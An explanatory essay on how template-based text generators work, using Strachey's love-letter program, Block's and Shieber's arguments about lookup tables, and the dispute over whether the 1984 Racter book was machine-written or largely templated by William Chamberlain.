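# Racter and the problem of judging a text generator whose workings are unpublished

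## How template generators work, and what output alone can show

A text generator is a program that produces sentences nobody typed in exactly that form. One such program, Racter, was credited with a 1984 book, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*. The version of Racter behind the book never reached the public, and the version that later went on sale seemed much simpler. Here, the claimed system is the version that someone says has certain abilities, and the released system is the version the public can run. When the two differ, or may differ, people must judge the claimed system mostly by its output. How much they can learn from that output depends on how such programs work.

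### Templates and slots

The basic device is the template, a piece of text that a person writes in advance with gaps called slots. To make a sentence, the program copies the fixed words and fills each slot with a word from a list, a word the user has just typed, or a word it chose earlier and stored.

The frame "The [adjective] baker sold a [object] to his [relative] from [town]" has four slots. If each slot has a list of 50 words and the program picks from each list at random, it can produce 50 × 50 × 50 × 50 = 6,250,000 different sentences. One person could write the frame and the lists in an afternoon.

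A large number of possible sentences is weak evidence that a program is sophisticated. Choice is usually measured in bits. One bit is the result of one fair coin toss, and a choice among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. For 6,250,000 sentences that is about 22.6, so 23 coin tosses are enough to pick out any sentence in the set. Whoever wrote the frame supplied the rest, including the grammar, the baker and the fact that bakers sell things to people, and it is the same in all 6.25 million sentences. A fifth slot would multiply the count by 50 without making the program any more sophisticated.

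Reusing an earlier choice is a better trick. Suppose the program stores the relative it picked and follows up with "The [same relative] has not spoken to him since." The two sentences now seem to be about somebody, and a reader may credit the program with a topic or a memory, though it only copied a stored word. Reuse adds no random choice and can reduce variety. If the last slot of a four-slot frame has to repeat the first, the number of possible outputs drops from 6.25 million to 125,000 (about 16.9 bits), yet the text may read better. Someone who ranked the programs with and without reuse by counting their distinct outputs could easily get the order wrong.

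### Strachey's love letters

The simplest well-documented example is a program that Christopher Strachey, a self-taught programmer, wrote in 1952. It ran on Manchester University's Ferranti Mark I computer and typed love letters signed M.U.C., for Manchester University Computer. Wardrip-Fruin, in *Digital Media Archaeology*, thinks it was probably the first experiment in digital literature. A copy of a letter went up on the department's notice board some time between August 1953 and May 1954 (Link 2006, *There Must Be an Angel*). Strachey's notes and routines are kept in Oxford (Bodleian Libraries, *'Love Letters' program, 1952*). Enough survives that Link could build an emulator of the Mark I and run the original program on it.

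The program prints two words of greeting and then goes round a loop five times. Each time it picks one of two frames at random:

- My [adjective] [noun] [adverb] [verb] your [adjective] [noun].
- You are my [adjective] [noun].

In the longer frame, the program also chooses at random whether to include each adjective and the adverb. If the short frame comes up twice in a row, the program joins the two sentences with a colon and drops the second "You are". It ends the letter with "Yours", an adverb and the signature. One of the letters Strachey published contains "My affection curiously clings to your passionate wish", which is missing only the first adjective, and then "My liking yearns for your heart", which has none of the optional words.

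The program chooses each word independently of the others. It keeps track only of its place in the letter and whether the last sentence used the short frame, so it has no reuse in the sense above. Strachey could certainly have made it do more, since his earlier draughts program looked several moves ahead before choosing one.

Wardrip-Fruin prints the complete word lists, which Strachey took largely from *Roget's Thesaurus*: 31 adjectives, 29 nouns, 21 adverbs, 25 verbs and 8 words of greeting. A long sentence with every slot filled has 31 × 29 × 21 × 25 × 31 × 29 = 424,305,525 possible versions. Including the optional slots and the short frame raises the total to about 474 million per sentence, so five sentences give roughly 2.4 × 10⁴³ letters, before counting the greeting and the sign-off. Link's figure of 318 billion letters must be far too low, since it is only about 750 times the count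 for one full sentence. All these letters come from two frames and 114 list entries, and about 144 bits are enough to specify the five sentences of any one letter.

Raymond Queneau wrote ten sonnets for *Cent mille milliards de poèmes* (1961) and had the pages cut into strips, one line to a strip, so that any first line can go with any second line, and so on through the fourteenth. That makes 10¹⁴ poems, fewer than Strachey's letters by a factor of 10²⁹, but they are much better to read because Queneau wrote every line whole and made them all rhyme and scan together. Strachey's notes for a second love-letter program also improve the text by having a person write more of it. They give each letter a theme, such as "Stop seeing that man", and a style, such as "reproachful", along with many sample sentences. Wardrip-Fruin suspects that the number of possible letters might not have increased at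 all, though the letters would have felt more varied.

Strachey's letters also show how a few samples can mislead. Some of the widely reprinted ones lack the word "love" only by chance. The omission could look deliberate, since Strachey was gay and homosexuality was then illegal in England, but Wardrip-Fruin checked the word lists and found love, loves, loving, lovingly, lovesick and lovable. The letter with the passionate wish has seven nouns, and seven random draws from a list of 29 will miss any given noun about 78 percent of the time.

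Someone who can run the program is much better off. Seeing all 29 nouns takes about 115 random draws on average. If the two frames are equally likely, a letter uses seven or eight nouns, so around fifteen letters should reveal the whole list. Exact repeats are informative too. If its 6.25 million possible sentences are equally likely, the baker template should produce its first duplicate after about 3,100 outputs. Schoenbeck (2013) argues in *Playing with Chance* that the impact of randomly generated works lies in this attempt to work through the underlying grammar. Output alone can show a great deal about simple templates, provided there is plenty of it and nobody has selected from it first.

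### What "a computer wrote this" can mean

The sentence "a computer wrote this" usually runs several claims together, and they need different evidence. It can mean:

- that one particular system produced the text, as opposed to another program, another version or a person;
- that people contributed little to the text;
- that the text is a fair sample of the output, because nobody selected it from a much larger pile;
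- that a certain mechanism was at work, the mechanism being the process inside the system that turns its input and stored data into text.

A text's provenance is a full record of which system and which people produced it, and how. Without that record, it is easy to prove one claim about how the text was produced and conclude another. For example, a witness who watched the text being printed can confirm that the machine produced it without knowing how much other output was thrown away.

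We know unusually well how Strachey's letters were made. The program survives, readers can see exactly what Strachey put into it, and its mechanism can be explained in a paragraph. We know less about how he selected the letters, because Wardrip-Fruin can only infer this from how they read. He thinks Strachey kept the ones that most clearly showed mindless permutation, since the joke lay in the process. If so, the selection made the program look worse than it was, which shows that people don't always choose outputs to make a program look better.

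Aarseth (1997), in *Perspectives on Ergodic Literature*, distinguishes three positions that people can hold in producing text with a machine. In preprocessing, they program the machine and load it with data before it generates anything. In coprocessing, they produce text in tandem with the machine. In postprocessing, they keep some of the output and exclude the rest. Different people may fill different positions.

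One of Aarseth's examples is Tale-Spin, a generator of animal fables by James Meehan. On its own, the program involves human work only before generation. Roger Schank later published an entertaining account of it that quoted seven of its botched stories and none of its successful ones, and his selection added human work after generation. In one botched story, a squirrel falls into a river, his friend rescues him, and gravity drowns, because the program treated gravity as a character who had also ended up in the water and had no friends to rescue it. Aarseth observes that people reprint and remember the failures. A reader who knew only Schank's seven stories would have a poor idea of what the program normally did.

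Aarseth's scheme records where people worked but not how much they did there. Montfort (2003), in *The Coding and Execution of the Author*, describes writing a 2,002-word palindrome with William Gillespie, using programs that checked whether text was reversible and searched word lists. They worked with the programs throughout, yet neither man felt that the software had been a co-author, partly because it never generated text for them to rewrite. Montfort also discusses *Static Void*, a book of machine-made sonnets whose makers apparently left the poems unedited to show readers what the program typically produces. He calls the result doggerel, and unselected output often reads that way.

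Human selection can be measured in bits, just as the program's random choices can. A person who prints the best of a thousand outputs supplies about 10 bits of choice, a little under half of the 22.6 bits in the baker template. A person who read all 6.25 million sentences the template can produce and printed the best one would supply all 22.6 bits, and the random numbers would contribute nothing.

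These distinctions carry over to language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of a text. A language model usually involves random choice too, but the odds are not equal as they are in Strachey's lists. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece, given all the text so far, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, typically billions of numbers set by training, so even a person who has the weights cannot read off the rules as Wardrip-Fruin read off Strachey's. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them private and offer an API, a connection through which outsiders send requests to a model on someone else's computers. Outsiders then have black-box access, which means they see what they send and what comes back, but not the code or the weights. They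 also cannot directly see whether the company has changed the model or added its own instructions to the request.

### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that good answers to anything an outsider might ask do not prove that something intelligent is producing them. He was arguing against the idea behind the Turing Test, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anybody says. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

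Block imagines a machine that replies sensibly throughout an hour of typed conversation but "has the intelligence of a toaster". The number of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is very large but finite. A large and clever team goes through them and records all those that read as a conversation in which at least one party makes sense, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, and the process continues until the hour is up.

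Block argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would arrive at its own remarks, whereas a pun from the table is one that some programmer thought of and put in. He is answering the objection that any machine's cleverness belongs to its programmers. He compares the table to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other, and so produces brilliant chess without thinking of any of the moves himself.

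The obvious objection is the size of the table. Block assumed 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, a figure he called utterly arbitrary, and a rate of a hundred sentences an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible for his argument to work, though he also speculated that the table might be stored in infinitely divisible matter.

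In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) accepts that a machine could in principle pass the test by looking up stored replies, but argues that it would have to be impossibly large. Suppose a judge draws k conversations at random from all the possible ones, and the machine does well in at least three quarters of them. A machine able to cope with fewer than half of all possible conversations would do this with a probability below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Such a result is therefore strong evidence that the machine can cope with at least half of all possible conversations, and a machine that works by lookup would need stored replies for all of those, including the ones that never took place.

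The number of plausible conversations grows exponentially with length. English carries roughly one bit per character, so there are about 2ⁿ plausible conversations of n characters. Shieber generously estimates the storage capacity of the accessible universe at 10²⁰⁰ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that is 664, which he rounds up to 670. A table of all plausible conversations would therefore exceed that capacity at around 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. The limit grows slowly with capacity, so even 10¹²⁰⁰ bits would raise it only to about 800 words.

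In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) later allowed for the time a signal needs to reach a distant part of the table and return, which cuts the limit from about 37 seconds to about 27. A ball of storage one mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre, could hold enough for 5.6 seconds of conversation, or about nineteen words at his assumed speaking rate.

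Block's claim about the concept of intelligence is compatible with Shieber's claim about which machines can exist. The physical limit is what matters for judging an actual program, and it rules out the full table.

Counting a program's possible outputs can show that it doesn't look its sentences up in a complete list, but not that it composes them in some richer way. A program with a vocabulary of 2,400 words could in principle produce 2,400²⁰, or about 4 × 10⁶⁷, different twenty-word strings. At a terabit per cubic centimetre, a list of them all would fill a ball nearly 14 light years in radius. Most of the strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10³⁰ made sense, a list of the sensible ones would take up several times the volume of the Earth.

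The inference fails because a template is a compressed table. A frame of sixteen fixed words and four slots, with 50 words for each slot, yields 6.25 million sentences of twenty words. Written out, the sentences would take 125 million words, while the frame and its lists take only 216. A hundred such frames with their own lists would take 21,600 words, fewer than most novels, and produce 625 million sentences. That is a tiny number compared with 10⁶⁷, but a program that chooses what to print doesn't have to cover the other strings. Slots that take the user's words save space in a similar way on the input side, since one rule can supply a reply to every sentence that contains "my mother". Block himself suggested that a machine that only has to do as well as most people could use a relatively small number of stored conversations plus a bag of tricks like those in ELIZA, a conversation program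 of 1966.

Shieber's calculation of size does not apply to a hybrid like that, but his sampling argument does, because a judge who can ask anything will probably soon hit on something the templates do not cover. But Shieber points out that a transcript of the conversation proves nothing to a third party, because someone who keeps the questions to topics the program handles well can get a flawless transcript out of a poor program. He calls this the "cooked demo" and thinks the only protection is to ask the questions oneself. He concedes that published science has the same weakness, and that readers trust it largely because incorrect results tend to fail when somebody repeats the experiment. Repeating an experiment on a text generator requires a system that other people can run, and the buyers of Racter's book had only the book.

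## Racter: the claims, the released program and the dispute

Two friends, William Chamberlain and Thomas Etter, created Racter. Chamberlain lived in New York, wrote short stories, television scripts and mass-market fiction, and programmed as an amateur. Etter was a professional programmer in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Constructing the Other Half of The Policeman's Beard*, Henrickson (2021) reconstructs what they did from 1980s press coverage, her correspondence with Chamberlain and an interview with Joan Hall, who illustrated *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*. The correspondence and the interview date from 2017, more than thirty years after the events.

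Neither man saw any need to document the work. Chamberlain reportedly taught the program its English while Etter did the basic coding. Henrickson sees "no convincing evidence" that Etter existed, apart from a few quotations in the press and Chamberlain's word. That seems too cautious, since at least two journalists quoted him at the time. But Etter had died by 2017, so of the two, only Chamberlain could still say how they had built Racter.

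### From the first sentence to the book

By Chamberlain's account, they began with a few rules, such as one requiring a verb in every sentence, and some short files of words sorted by category. They used random numbers to make the choices, and the first sentence the program produced was "Hot wines are wounding our cold expatriot." They shortened "raconteur" to "Racter" because their first computer, an Ohio Scientific, could not handle file names longer than six characters.

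According to the author note in the 1984 book, Chamberlain had spent five years on the program, so he probably started around 1979. In January 1980 the editors of *Omni*, a magazine of popular science and science fiction, bought a story called "Soft Ions" before it had been written or generated, and their money helped Chamberlain and Etter improve Racter. The story came out in October 1981. A writer for the *Boston Phoenix* called it "schematic nonsense", but she found it accessible enough that she could almost believe Chamberlain's prediction that Racter would soon be ready to write for pulp fiction readers.

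"Soft Ions" is more than 2,000 words long and has a plot of sorts. Helene, a maid, and John, a quantum logician, go to supper at Mathew's apartment with Wendy and Mark, an oboist who would like to own cougars. They quarrel about electrons and John's pleated jacket. Mathew, who turns out to be a psychiatrist, tries to work out why Helene is upset. The narrator then gives up on the story, saying it could go on for ever ("after all, I'm a computer"), and adds that Wendy is an acolyte.

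*The Policeman's Beard is Half Constructed* (1984), whose title page credits "Computer Prose and Poetry by Racter", reprints "Soft Ions" alongside poems, limericks, short essays, dialogues between invented characters and two conversations in which a person types the replies. Chamberlain signed the introduction in March 1984, and the copyright page gives October 1984 for the first printing, although some sources date the book to 1983 or 1985. The 1983 date may have arisen because Racter's work was shown at the Whitney Museum in New York that year, or because Chamberlain had generated some of the text by then.

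Warner, the publisher, advertised it as "the first book ever written by a computer". Computers had certainly produced text before, including Strachey's love letters and the murder mysteries that a University of Wisconsin group's program was writing in the early 1970s. Henrickson allows that the book may have been the first such book printed and marketed to a mass readership. The other books she traces to Warner's new software division were guides to computer programs, while this one was for people with no interest in how computers worked.

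The US Copyright Office listed Racter as an author of the book but not as a claimant of the copyright, according to *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art* (2019). The copyright notice names Chamberlain and Hall. None of this is evidence of how the text was produced, because a copyright registration records what the applicants declare.

### The home version and INRAC

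By 1985 people could buy two products from this work. One was a home version of Racter, which the software company Mindscape sold for Apple, Macintosh, IBM and Amiga computers at $44.95 to $69.95. Sources disagree about whether it appeared in 1984 or 1985, and Henrickson says only "no later than 1985". A *PC Magazine* columnist had tried some version of Racter by the issue of 25 December 1984, and the *New York Times* reviewed the program in May 1985. The simplest explanation is that the IBM version came out near the end of 1984 and the others followed. The Amiga version must have come later, since the Amiga only went on sale in 1985.

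The home version held conversations. It picked out nouns and verbs from what the user typed and put them into prepared phrases. It replied at length, and the reviewer for the *Times* doubted that users could "get Racter to shut up long enough to get a word in". It mentioned current celebrities and could refer back to earlier conversations, because it saved a limited number of variables to a file. It did not write standalone stories or poems like those that fill the book.

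The other product was INRAC, the programming language that Chamberlain and Etter had developed for Racter. It cost between $244.95 and $349, around five times as much as the game. The company selling it gave contact details for what seems to be a house in a residential part of Staten Island, and a business selling vitamin supplements for horses appears to have used the same details. Henrickson calls the operation a cottage industry. The loss of the original code is therefore less suspicious than it would be at a large firm, which would normally have kept archives and backups.

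Chamberlain writes in the book's introduction that Racter "was written in compiled BASIC" on a small computer with a Z80 processor and 64 kilobytes of memory. Some online accounts have "compiled ASIC", which is a copying error. Henrickson, however, says Racter ran on INRAC. Both can be true if the BASIC program was a general engine that carried out instructions written in INRAC, and the INRAC files held the templates and word lists. This is an inference, but many programs of the kind work like that. If it is right, "Racter" could mean the engine alone or the engine with a particular set of files, and the same engine could produce good or bad prose depending on the files.

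"The version that wrote the book" is also an imprecise phrase because the claimed system was probably several systems. "Soft Ions" is about three years older than the rest of the book's first printing, and Chamberlain and Etter had changed computers since their first experiments. The two conversations also look different on the page, with a question mark before each of Hall's replies and another symbol before Chamberlain's. Changing a prompt is a trivial edit, so the difference proves little, but it suggests that Chamberlain gathered the pieces from a program that was still changing.

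### What Chamberlain and the publisher claimed

Chamberlain makes his best-known claim in the first lines of the introduction. He writes that, apart from the introduction, "the writing in this book was all done by a computer", and that the text "has been proofread for spelling but otherwise is completely unedited". Reference works still repeat the claim that a computer did the writing. History of Information's *The First Book Written by a Computer Program* describes the volume as "entirely written by a computer program" except for the introduction.

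Warner goes further in the author note, presenting Racter as the "most highly developed artificial writer" in its field, able to write "without promptings from a human operator", and quoting its programmer as saying that it "needs no input from the outside world" once it is running. Warner also describes Racter as working on a first novel and sharing an apartment in Greenwich Village with a human programmer, so the note can't be read as a technical description. The claim about input is also wrong for part of the book, since the two conversations consist largely of questions to Hall and Chamberlain and remarks built on what they typed.

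The technical claims are in the introduction and in an essay that Chamberlain published the same year. He explains that Racter conjugates regular and irregular verbs, forms plurals, remembers the gender of nouns and can keep things it has chosen at random and bring them back later in the text. Chamberlain is frank about the effect of this reuse, which the previous section described. Racter "seems to spin a thread of what might initially pass for coherent thinking", he writes. But he also says that the output is "no longer of a preprogrammed form". *Getting a Computer to Write About Itself* adds that the program "does not merely substitute words or phrases" inside large ready-made frames, because the result would sound stilted. The later dispute centres on this denial. Chamberlain and Etter had tried to make the program build sentences and paragraphs from "smaller elemental building blocks".

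He explains the method with slips of paper. Somebody writes thousands of words and rules of composition on slips, sorts them into piles and throws dice to get started. The rules determine which pile to draw from next, and a slip can carry a rule that leads to further piles. This would take absurdly long by hand, but a computer can do it quickly.

A procedure like this can work with slips of any size. In the introduction, Chamberlain lists what the program can choose and store as words, "clause or sentence forms, paragraph structures, indeed whole story forms". Suppose a story form calls for ten paragraphs, and the program picks each one from five paragraph forms written for that position. That gives 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, different skeletons before the program fills any slots. If each paragraph form runs to 100 words, a person has to write only 5,000 words. Chamberlain could truthfully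 say that such a program assembles its stories from smaller blocks, even though he would have written nearly every hundred-word stretch of the output himself.

The denial means little because Chamberlain never says how long the longest stored stretch of text was. His description fits a program that chooses a subject, then a verb that suits it, then an object, but it also fits a quite different program that chooses between finished paragraphs with gaps in them.

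His other argument, that swapping words in large constructs would sound stilted, is also weak. How the result sounds depends on how well a person has matched the lists to the frame. Queneau's sonnets are made of whole lines that he wrote in advance, and they read well. Racter's prose is often stilted. Its characters get "hungrily famished", and the phrase "at all events" recurs throughout.

### What journalists and reviewers reported

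Michael Miller's article in the *Wall Street Journal* of 30 January 1985, quoted by Henrickson, gives the clearest early account of how Racter worked. Miller wrote that the program strings words and phrases together at random, but follows rules of grammar and stores enough information about each of its 2,400 words to tell sense from nonsense, so it allows "Sarah ravenously ate the lettuce" but not "Sarah coldly flew the parking meter". Programmers can get this effect by giving every noun a class, such as person, food or vehicle, and recording which classes each verb accepts as subject and object.

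Some of the book supports Miller's account. People bolt lamb, quaff sherry and sip seltzer, so these verbs are matched to suitable food and drink. Other verbs are used much more loosely. In a mock-Shakespearean dialogue, Richard and Buckingham discuss whether weeks can be slaughtered. Chamberlain either classified some verbs carefully and left others open, or broke the rule on purpose because the results were funnier.

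Miller added in passing that the program's lexicon also held "a handful of prefabricated sentences, proverbs and quotations" that it occasionally inserted. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the output was no longer preprogrammed, though it is consistent with the claim that a computer printed it unedited. Etter had told Miller that "we think of Racter as an artificial lunatic", and Miller probably got his account of the method from one of the makers as well. If so, the makers acknowledged within months of publication that the program contained some ready-made text, and the dispute since then has been over how much.

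The mathematician and columnist A. K. Dewdney, who wrote about Racter in *Scientific American* the same month, asked Etter how the program worked but learned little. Etter described it as an unwieldy "accretion of rules and conventions" whose commands were hard to summarise. Dewdney reported that over five years Etter and Chamberlain had wrapped newer layers of software around older, more primitive ones, and had never taken the program apart to analyse and document it. Chamberlain's published descriptions may have been vague because nobody, himself included, had a clear picture of the whole program.

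Dewdney also recalled a student project to imitate the poems of e. e. cummings with a computer grammar. It produced "about a bushel of poetry", nearly all of it terrible, and he could remember one good line. He argued that chance alone will sooner or later produce something fairly impressive. He thought Racter's most important feature was its system of conjugation, because readers forgive nonsense far more readily than bad grammar. This helps correct Chamberlain's emphasis on "perfect English". Correct verb endings do a great deal to make a text look composed, but they are among the easier things to program, since most verbs follow a rule and the rest fit in a table.

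In December 1984, two months after the book's first printing, Chamberlain told *PC Magazine* that Racter was not artificial intelligence. "True AI depends on the instrument learning something," he said, while Racter was as closed a system as Pascal's mechanical calculator. This contradicts nothing he had claimed before, though people sometimes read it as an admission. The book's author note already calls Racter "fundamentally different" from artificial intelligence programming. Whether Racter could learn is also irrelevant to the dispute, because a program that builds sentences word by word from a fixed grammar is just as closed as one that prints stored paragraphs.

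James Langdell, who interviewed him, had tried the program and thought its voice "most resembles that of Bill Chamberlain". Hall told Henrickson in 2017 that a lot of the output, though random, reflected Chamberlain's sense of humour. She nevertheless regards Racter as the book's true author.

Mark Olsen reviewed INRAC for the journal *Computers and the Humanities* in 1989. He counted its built-in conjugation system and support for lists of related words among its sophisticated features, but judged the language "rather poorly designed and implemented". Two of the abilities that Chamberlain had advertised were therefore real, and anyone could buy them for a few hundred dollars. Of the advertised abilities, however, these two are the least useful for judging how much of the text a person had written.

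Jorn Barger made the main case against the book in a 1993 article for *The Journal of Computer Game Design*, which he later put on his website. He declared in one heading that the book "Was Largely Prefab!" Barger knew INRAC first-hand. He called its editor "a disastrous antique" but thought the language had "untapped capability" for anyone patient enough to learn its messy syntax. According to Henrickson, Barger argued that the commercial INRAC could not have been the version behind Racter, and that Racter used deliberately wacky templates in "a style that's really Chamberlain's".

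These two conclusions need different evidence. The first would hold if the makers kept a better INRAC for themselves and sold a cut-down one. The second is about who wrote the sentences, so it would hold even if the two versions were identical. Barger's remark about untapped capability weakens the first conclusion a little, because if the INRAC on sale could do more than the home version of Racter used, the makers may not have needed a secret, better one to produce the book.

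Chamberlain's letter to Henrickson contains probably the best evidence for the second conclusion. He wrote that the operations had become much more complex over the years, but that the basic method was still that of an old joke. Somebody asks who that VARIABLE was that he saw you with last night, and you reply that it was no VARIABLE, it was a VARIABLE. If all three variables differ, he wrote, there is nothing, but if the first two are the same, there is the beginning of what one might charitably call thought, "though of course nothing could be farther from the truth".

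That is a two-sentence template with three slots, the second of which repeats the word in the first. A list of 50 words yields 2,500 jokes, and everything that makes them jokes came from a music-hall comedian. In 1984 Chamberlain had said that the program did more than fill in templates of this kind, yet he chose one to show someone what had always been at the heart of Racter. His choice is limited evidence of how the program worked, because he was being funny and was writing thirty-three years later.

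### Selection, pictures and the question of authorship

The claim that the book is "completely unedited" doesn't account for choosing and ordering the pieces to print, which is a large part of what editors do. Henrickson points out that Chamberlain did both and mentions neither in the introduction. Nobody recorded how much output he threw away, so it is impossible to calculate how many bits of information his choice supplied. Such selection can greatly affect a reader's impression, as Dewdney's bushel of bad cummings shows.

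People worked in all three of Aarseth's positions. Chamberlain and Etter wrote the rules and the files before the program generated anything, Hall and Chamberlain typed their halves of the two conversations while it ran, and Chamberlain selected and arranged the results afterwards.

Hall's pictures were also part of the work done after the program had produced the text. She made collages from computer graphics and old engravings, many from periodicals she had bought at Paris flea markets, and chose images by how each text made her feel. One text moves from electrons to lettuce, then to cats and dogs, and then to a broken mirror. Across the bottom of those pages, a dog chases a cat towards a mirror in numbered pieces, and both animals have atoms in their bodies. The picture connects subjects that the text only lists, and a reader could easily credit the program with the connection. Josef Ernst,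 a critic who wrote about computer poetry in 1992, thought that the illustrations alone made Racter's output "palatable and printable". That is harsh on some of the shorter poems, but he was right to count the pictures as part of what readers were judging.

Critics have drawn very different lessons from the book, some of which depend on facts about the program that nobody has. In 2002 the experimental poet Christian Bök celebrated it as an "obit for classic poets", a sign that literature no longer needs a human author. That is at least arguable if Racter composed its sentences from single words. But if Chamberlain, a professional author, wrote most of the sentences and the program changed the nouns, the book still depended on a human author. Ernst held that communication happens only between people, and that readers of Racter recreate an image of it. His argument doesn't depend on how the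 program worked, since he never credited it with anything to say.

### Three explanations

The book reads better than anything the home version printed. People have accounted for the difference in three ways, and the first two overlap.

The same engine may have run with richer files. Chamberlain says that what the computer forms "is dependent upon what it finds in its files", so different files would give different writing. Long stories would have been no use in the conversation partner Mindscape was selling, so the makers may have left out whatever they had written to generate essays and verse. The book's two conversations support this, though readers who admire the book tend to quote other pages. The conversations are much like what buyers of the home version got. Racter asks Chamberlain for his name, occupation and home town, then works "time domain reflectometrist" and "New York City"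 into its remarks about Telemann and lettuce.

This explanation accounts for the difference between the two programs, but not for the contents of the richer files. Those files could have held a detailed grammar and thousands of classified words, or prewritten stories with blanks to fill in.

The second explanation is that they held long templates by Chamberlain. This is roughly Barger's view, and several facts support it. Whole passages recur in the output with a few words changed. Chamberlain lists "whole story forms" among the things the program could store. People who knew him heard his voice in the text. The plot of "Soft Ions" is also very hard to explain otherwise. Four of the five characters have a stated profession, the narrator makes a small mystery of the psychiatrist's, and the last line discloses the fifth with a "believe it or not". A program that built the story from small blocks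 would have to identify, 2,000 words in, whose job it had not yet mentioned and save it for the end. A person writing a story-length template would do that without thinking, and would need only a slot for the job. Shortly before the last line, the narrator also recaps the story accurately, including Helene's braid, John's electrons and Mark's cougars, which is easy to produce with stored words in a fixed frame.

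The hardware had room for a template of "Soft Ions". The story takes up about 14 kilobytes as plain text, a little over a fifth of the memory Chamberlain mentions, and the program could read more from its files. A template with only a handful of slots can produce millions of versions, so Chamberlain could have used one and still honestly written that nobody knew in advance what would come out.

The second explanation also requires relatively little dishonesty. If the program printed a long template with the slots filled, and Chamberlain corrected the spelling and sent it to the publisher, then the computer did produce the pages and he did leave them otherwise unedited. The introduction would be misleading and the sentence about preprogrammed form would stretch the truth, but he would not have had to invent an event. The denial in his essay is harder to defend, though the word "merely" makes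 it partly defensible, since Racter did conjugate verbs and keep track of what it had chosen.

The third explanation, that somebody wrote or rewrote the text by hand, would mean that the opening of the introduction is false. Chamberlain had the skill to do it, and after January 1980 he owed a magazine a story. But parts of the text look like mistakes no writer would bother to fake. Towards the end of "Soft Ions" the guests know their powwow to be "perpetual and inexorable; scared". The last word is attached to nothing, isn't funny, and looks like an adjective that a program put in the wrong place. A very patient hoaxer might have planted it, but it seems more likely that a program printed the page and Chamberlain left it unchanged.

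Chamberlain could still have retouched the text lightly, changing a verb or cutting a dull sentence, without leaving a trace. Some errors survive, but that doesn't show that he left them all. Hall is the closest to an outside witness. If she typed her own half of "Conversation Between Racter and Joan", she saw the program answer her, but she illustrated the other pieces from text that Chamberlain had given her.

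The most probable explanation combines the first two: the engine could really conjugate verbs, choose words by class and remember its choices, but it worked from files in which Chamberlain had written much of the prose, including some whole stories. The short poems are the most likely to have been built from something closer to his elemental building blocks, since three lines about a utensil among the dead need no plot. Selection could also have improved these poems the most, because they are quick to read and discard.

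### What the missing code would settle

If the original program and its files were found, anyone could open the files and see whether they held single words or paragraphs, which would settle the question of mechanism. The text could also be tested for tampering. Chamberlain says that they seeded random number generators, and such a generator produces the same series of numbers every time it starts from the same seed. Someone with the program, the files and the seed could therefore reproduce a piece exactly and compare it with the book word for word.

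Without the seed, one could only check whether the program was capable of producing a given sentence. This check would expose a rewritten passage if it used a word or construction absent from the files, but it would miss any change that swapped one listed word for another. To learn how the output was selected, one would need the discarded printouts, because the code would not show this.

Chamberlain later wrote GREGORY, which extended what Racter did and added pictures, sound and speech. Henrickson describes its text pouring onto the screen in front of the user. GREGORY shows that Chamberlain could build a fast text generator that other people could watch, but he built it after Racter and on much better machines, so it doesn't fill the gap in the evidence about Racter.

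The crudeness of the home version is only limited evidence that the original was crude, though many people have reasoned that it must have been. Suppose someone initially considers a strong original and a weak one equally likely, and thinks a strong original would have led to a crude home version half the time and a weak one nine times in ten. Seeing the crude version should then raise the probability of a weak original from 50 percent to about 64 percent. These numbers are invented, but the strength of the evidence depends on the difference between the two likelihoods, and the makers of a strong program might have had ordinary reasons to sell a weak one. They were making a game that had to talk back, and they had a more expensive product, INRAC, that they would not have wanted to give away inside a cheap one.

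By Chamberlain's own description, the claimed system ran on a machine with 64 kilobytes of memory. The Macintosh and the Amiga had more, so the size of home computers does not explain why the better program was never sold.

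## Racter: what its transcripts show about its templates

The code behind the book is lost, but plenty of output survives from the program sold to the public. On 18 and 19 December 1986, a user who gave the name Walrus questioned Racter on a Commodore Amiga and kept the results. *Two Conversations With Racter* prints both sessions, along with a sample chat from Mindscape's booklet. Racter repeats itself so often in these conversations that a reader can work out many of its templates without examining the program.

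The page describes the transcripts as verbatim, and they probably are, more or less, but somebody evidently retyped them. Einstein appears once as "Elinstein", and a character hums "vulnerablely" on the first day and "vulnerably" on the second. Small differences in spelling therefore mean little, but mistyping is unlikely to produce a long run of matching words.

### Lining up the repeats

When Walrus asked whether Racter had met ELIZA, the reply included an outburst beginning "Computing! Computing!" Later outbursts began "Imbecility! Imbecility!", "Weirdness! Weirdness!" and "Art! Art!" Side by side, the four give this template:

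> [Topic]! [Topic]! I'm [mad] and [mad] and [angry]! If you [drink] wine is that [topic]? If you [eat] [meat] or [vegetable] is that [topic]? No, [topic] is a [trouble] and a [trouble]. Wine is wine and [same vegetable] is [same vegetable]. [User's name], that is a [trouble]!

The "Computing!" version has 44 words. Of these, 23 are fixed, 18 fill slots, and three are articles that the program has to match to the next word, as in "a tragedy and an ambiguity". Only eleven of the slots need a fresh choice. One takes the user's name, and the other six repeat the topic or the vegetable. Even so, the words in these four versions could be recombined to make about two million other versions.

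"Wine" is probably fixed text rather than another slot. Characters in Racter's stories also drink champagne and seltzer, but a slot with three equally likely drinks would produce the same drink four times in a row only once in 27 tries.

The sentence that starts "if religion is enthrallingly captivating" appears in six versions, two about religion, two about music, and one each about imbecility and knowledge. Comparing them reveals slots where a reader would hardly expect them. "Since" alternates with "in consequence of the fact that", and "anyhow" with "anyway" and "nevertheless". Racter's pompous manner comes partly from lists of long-winded synonyms for ordinary conjunctions.

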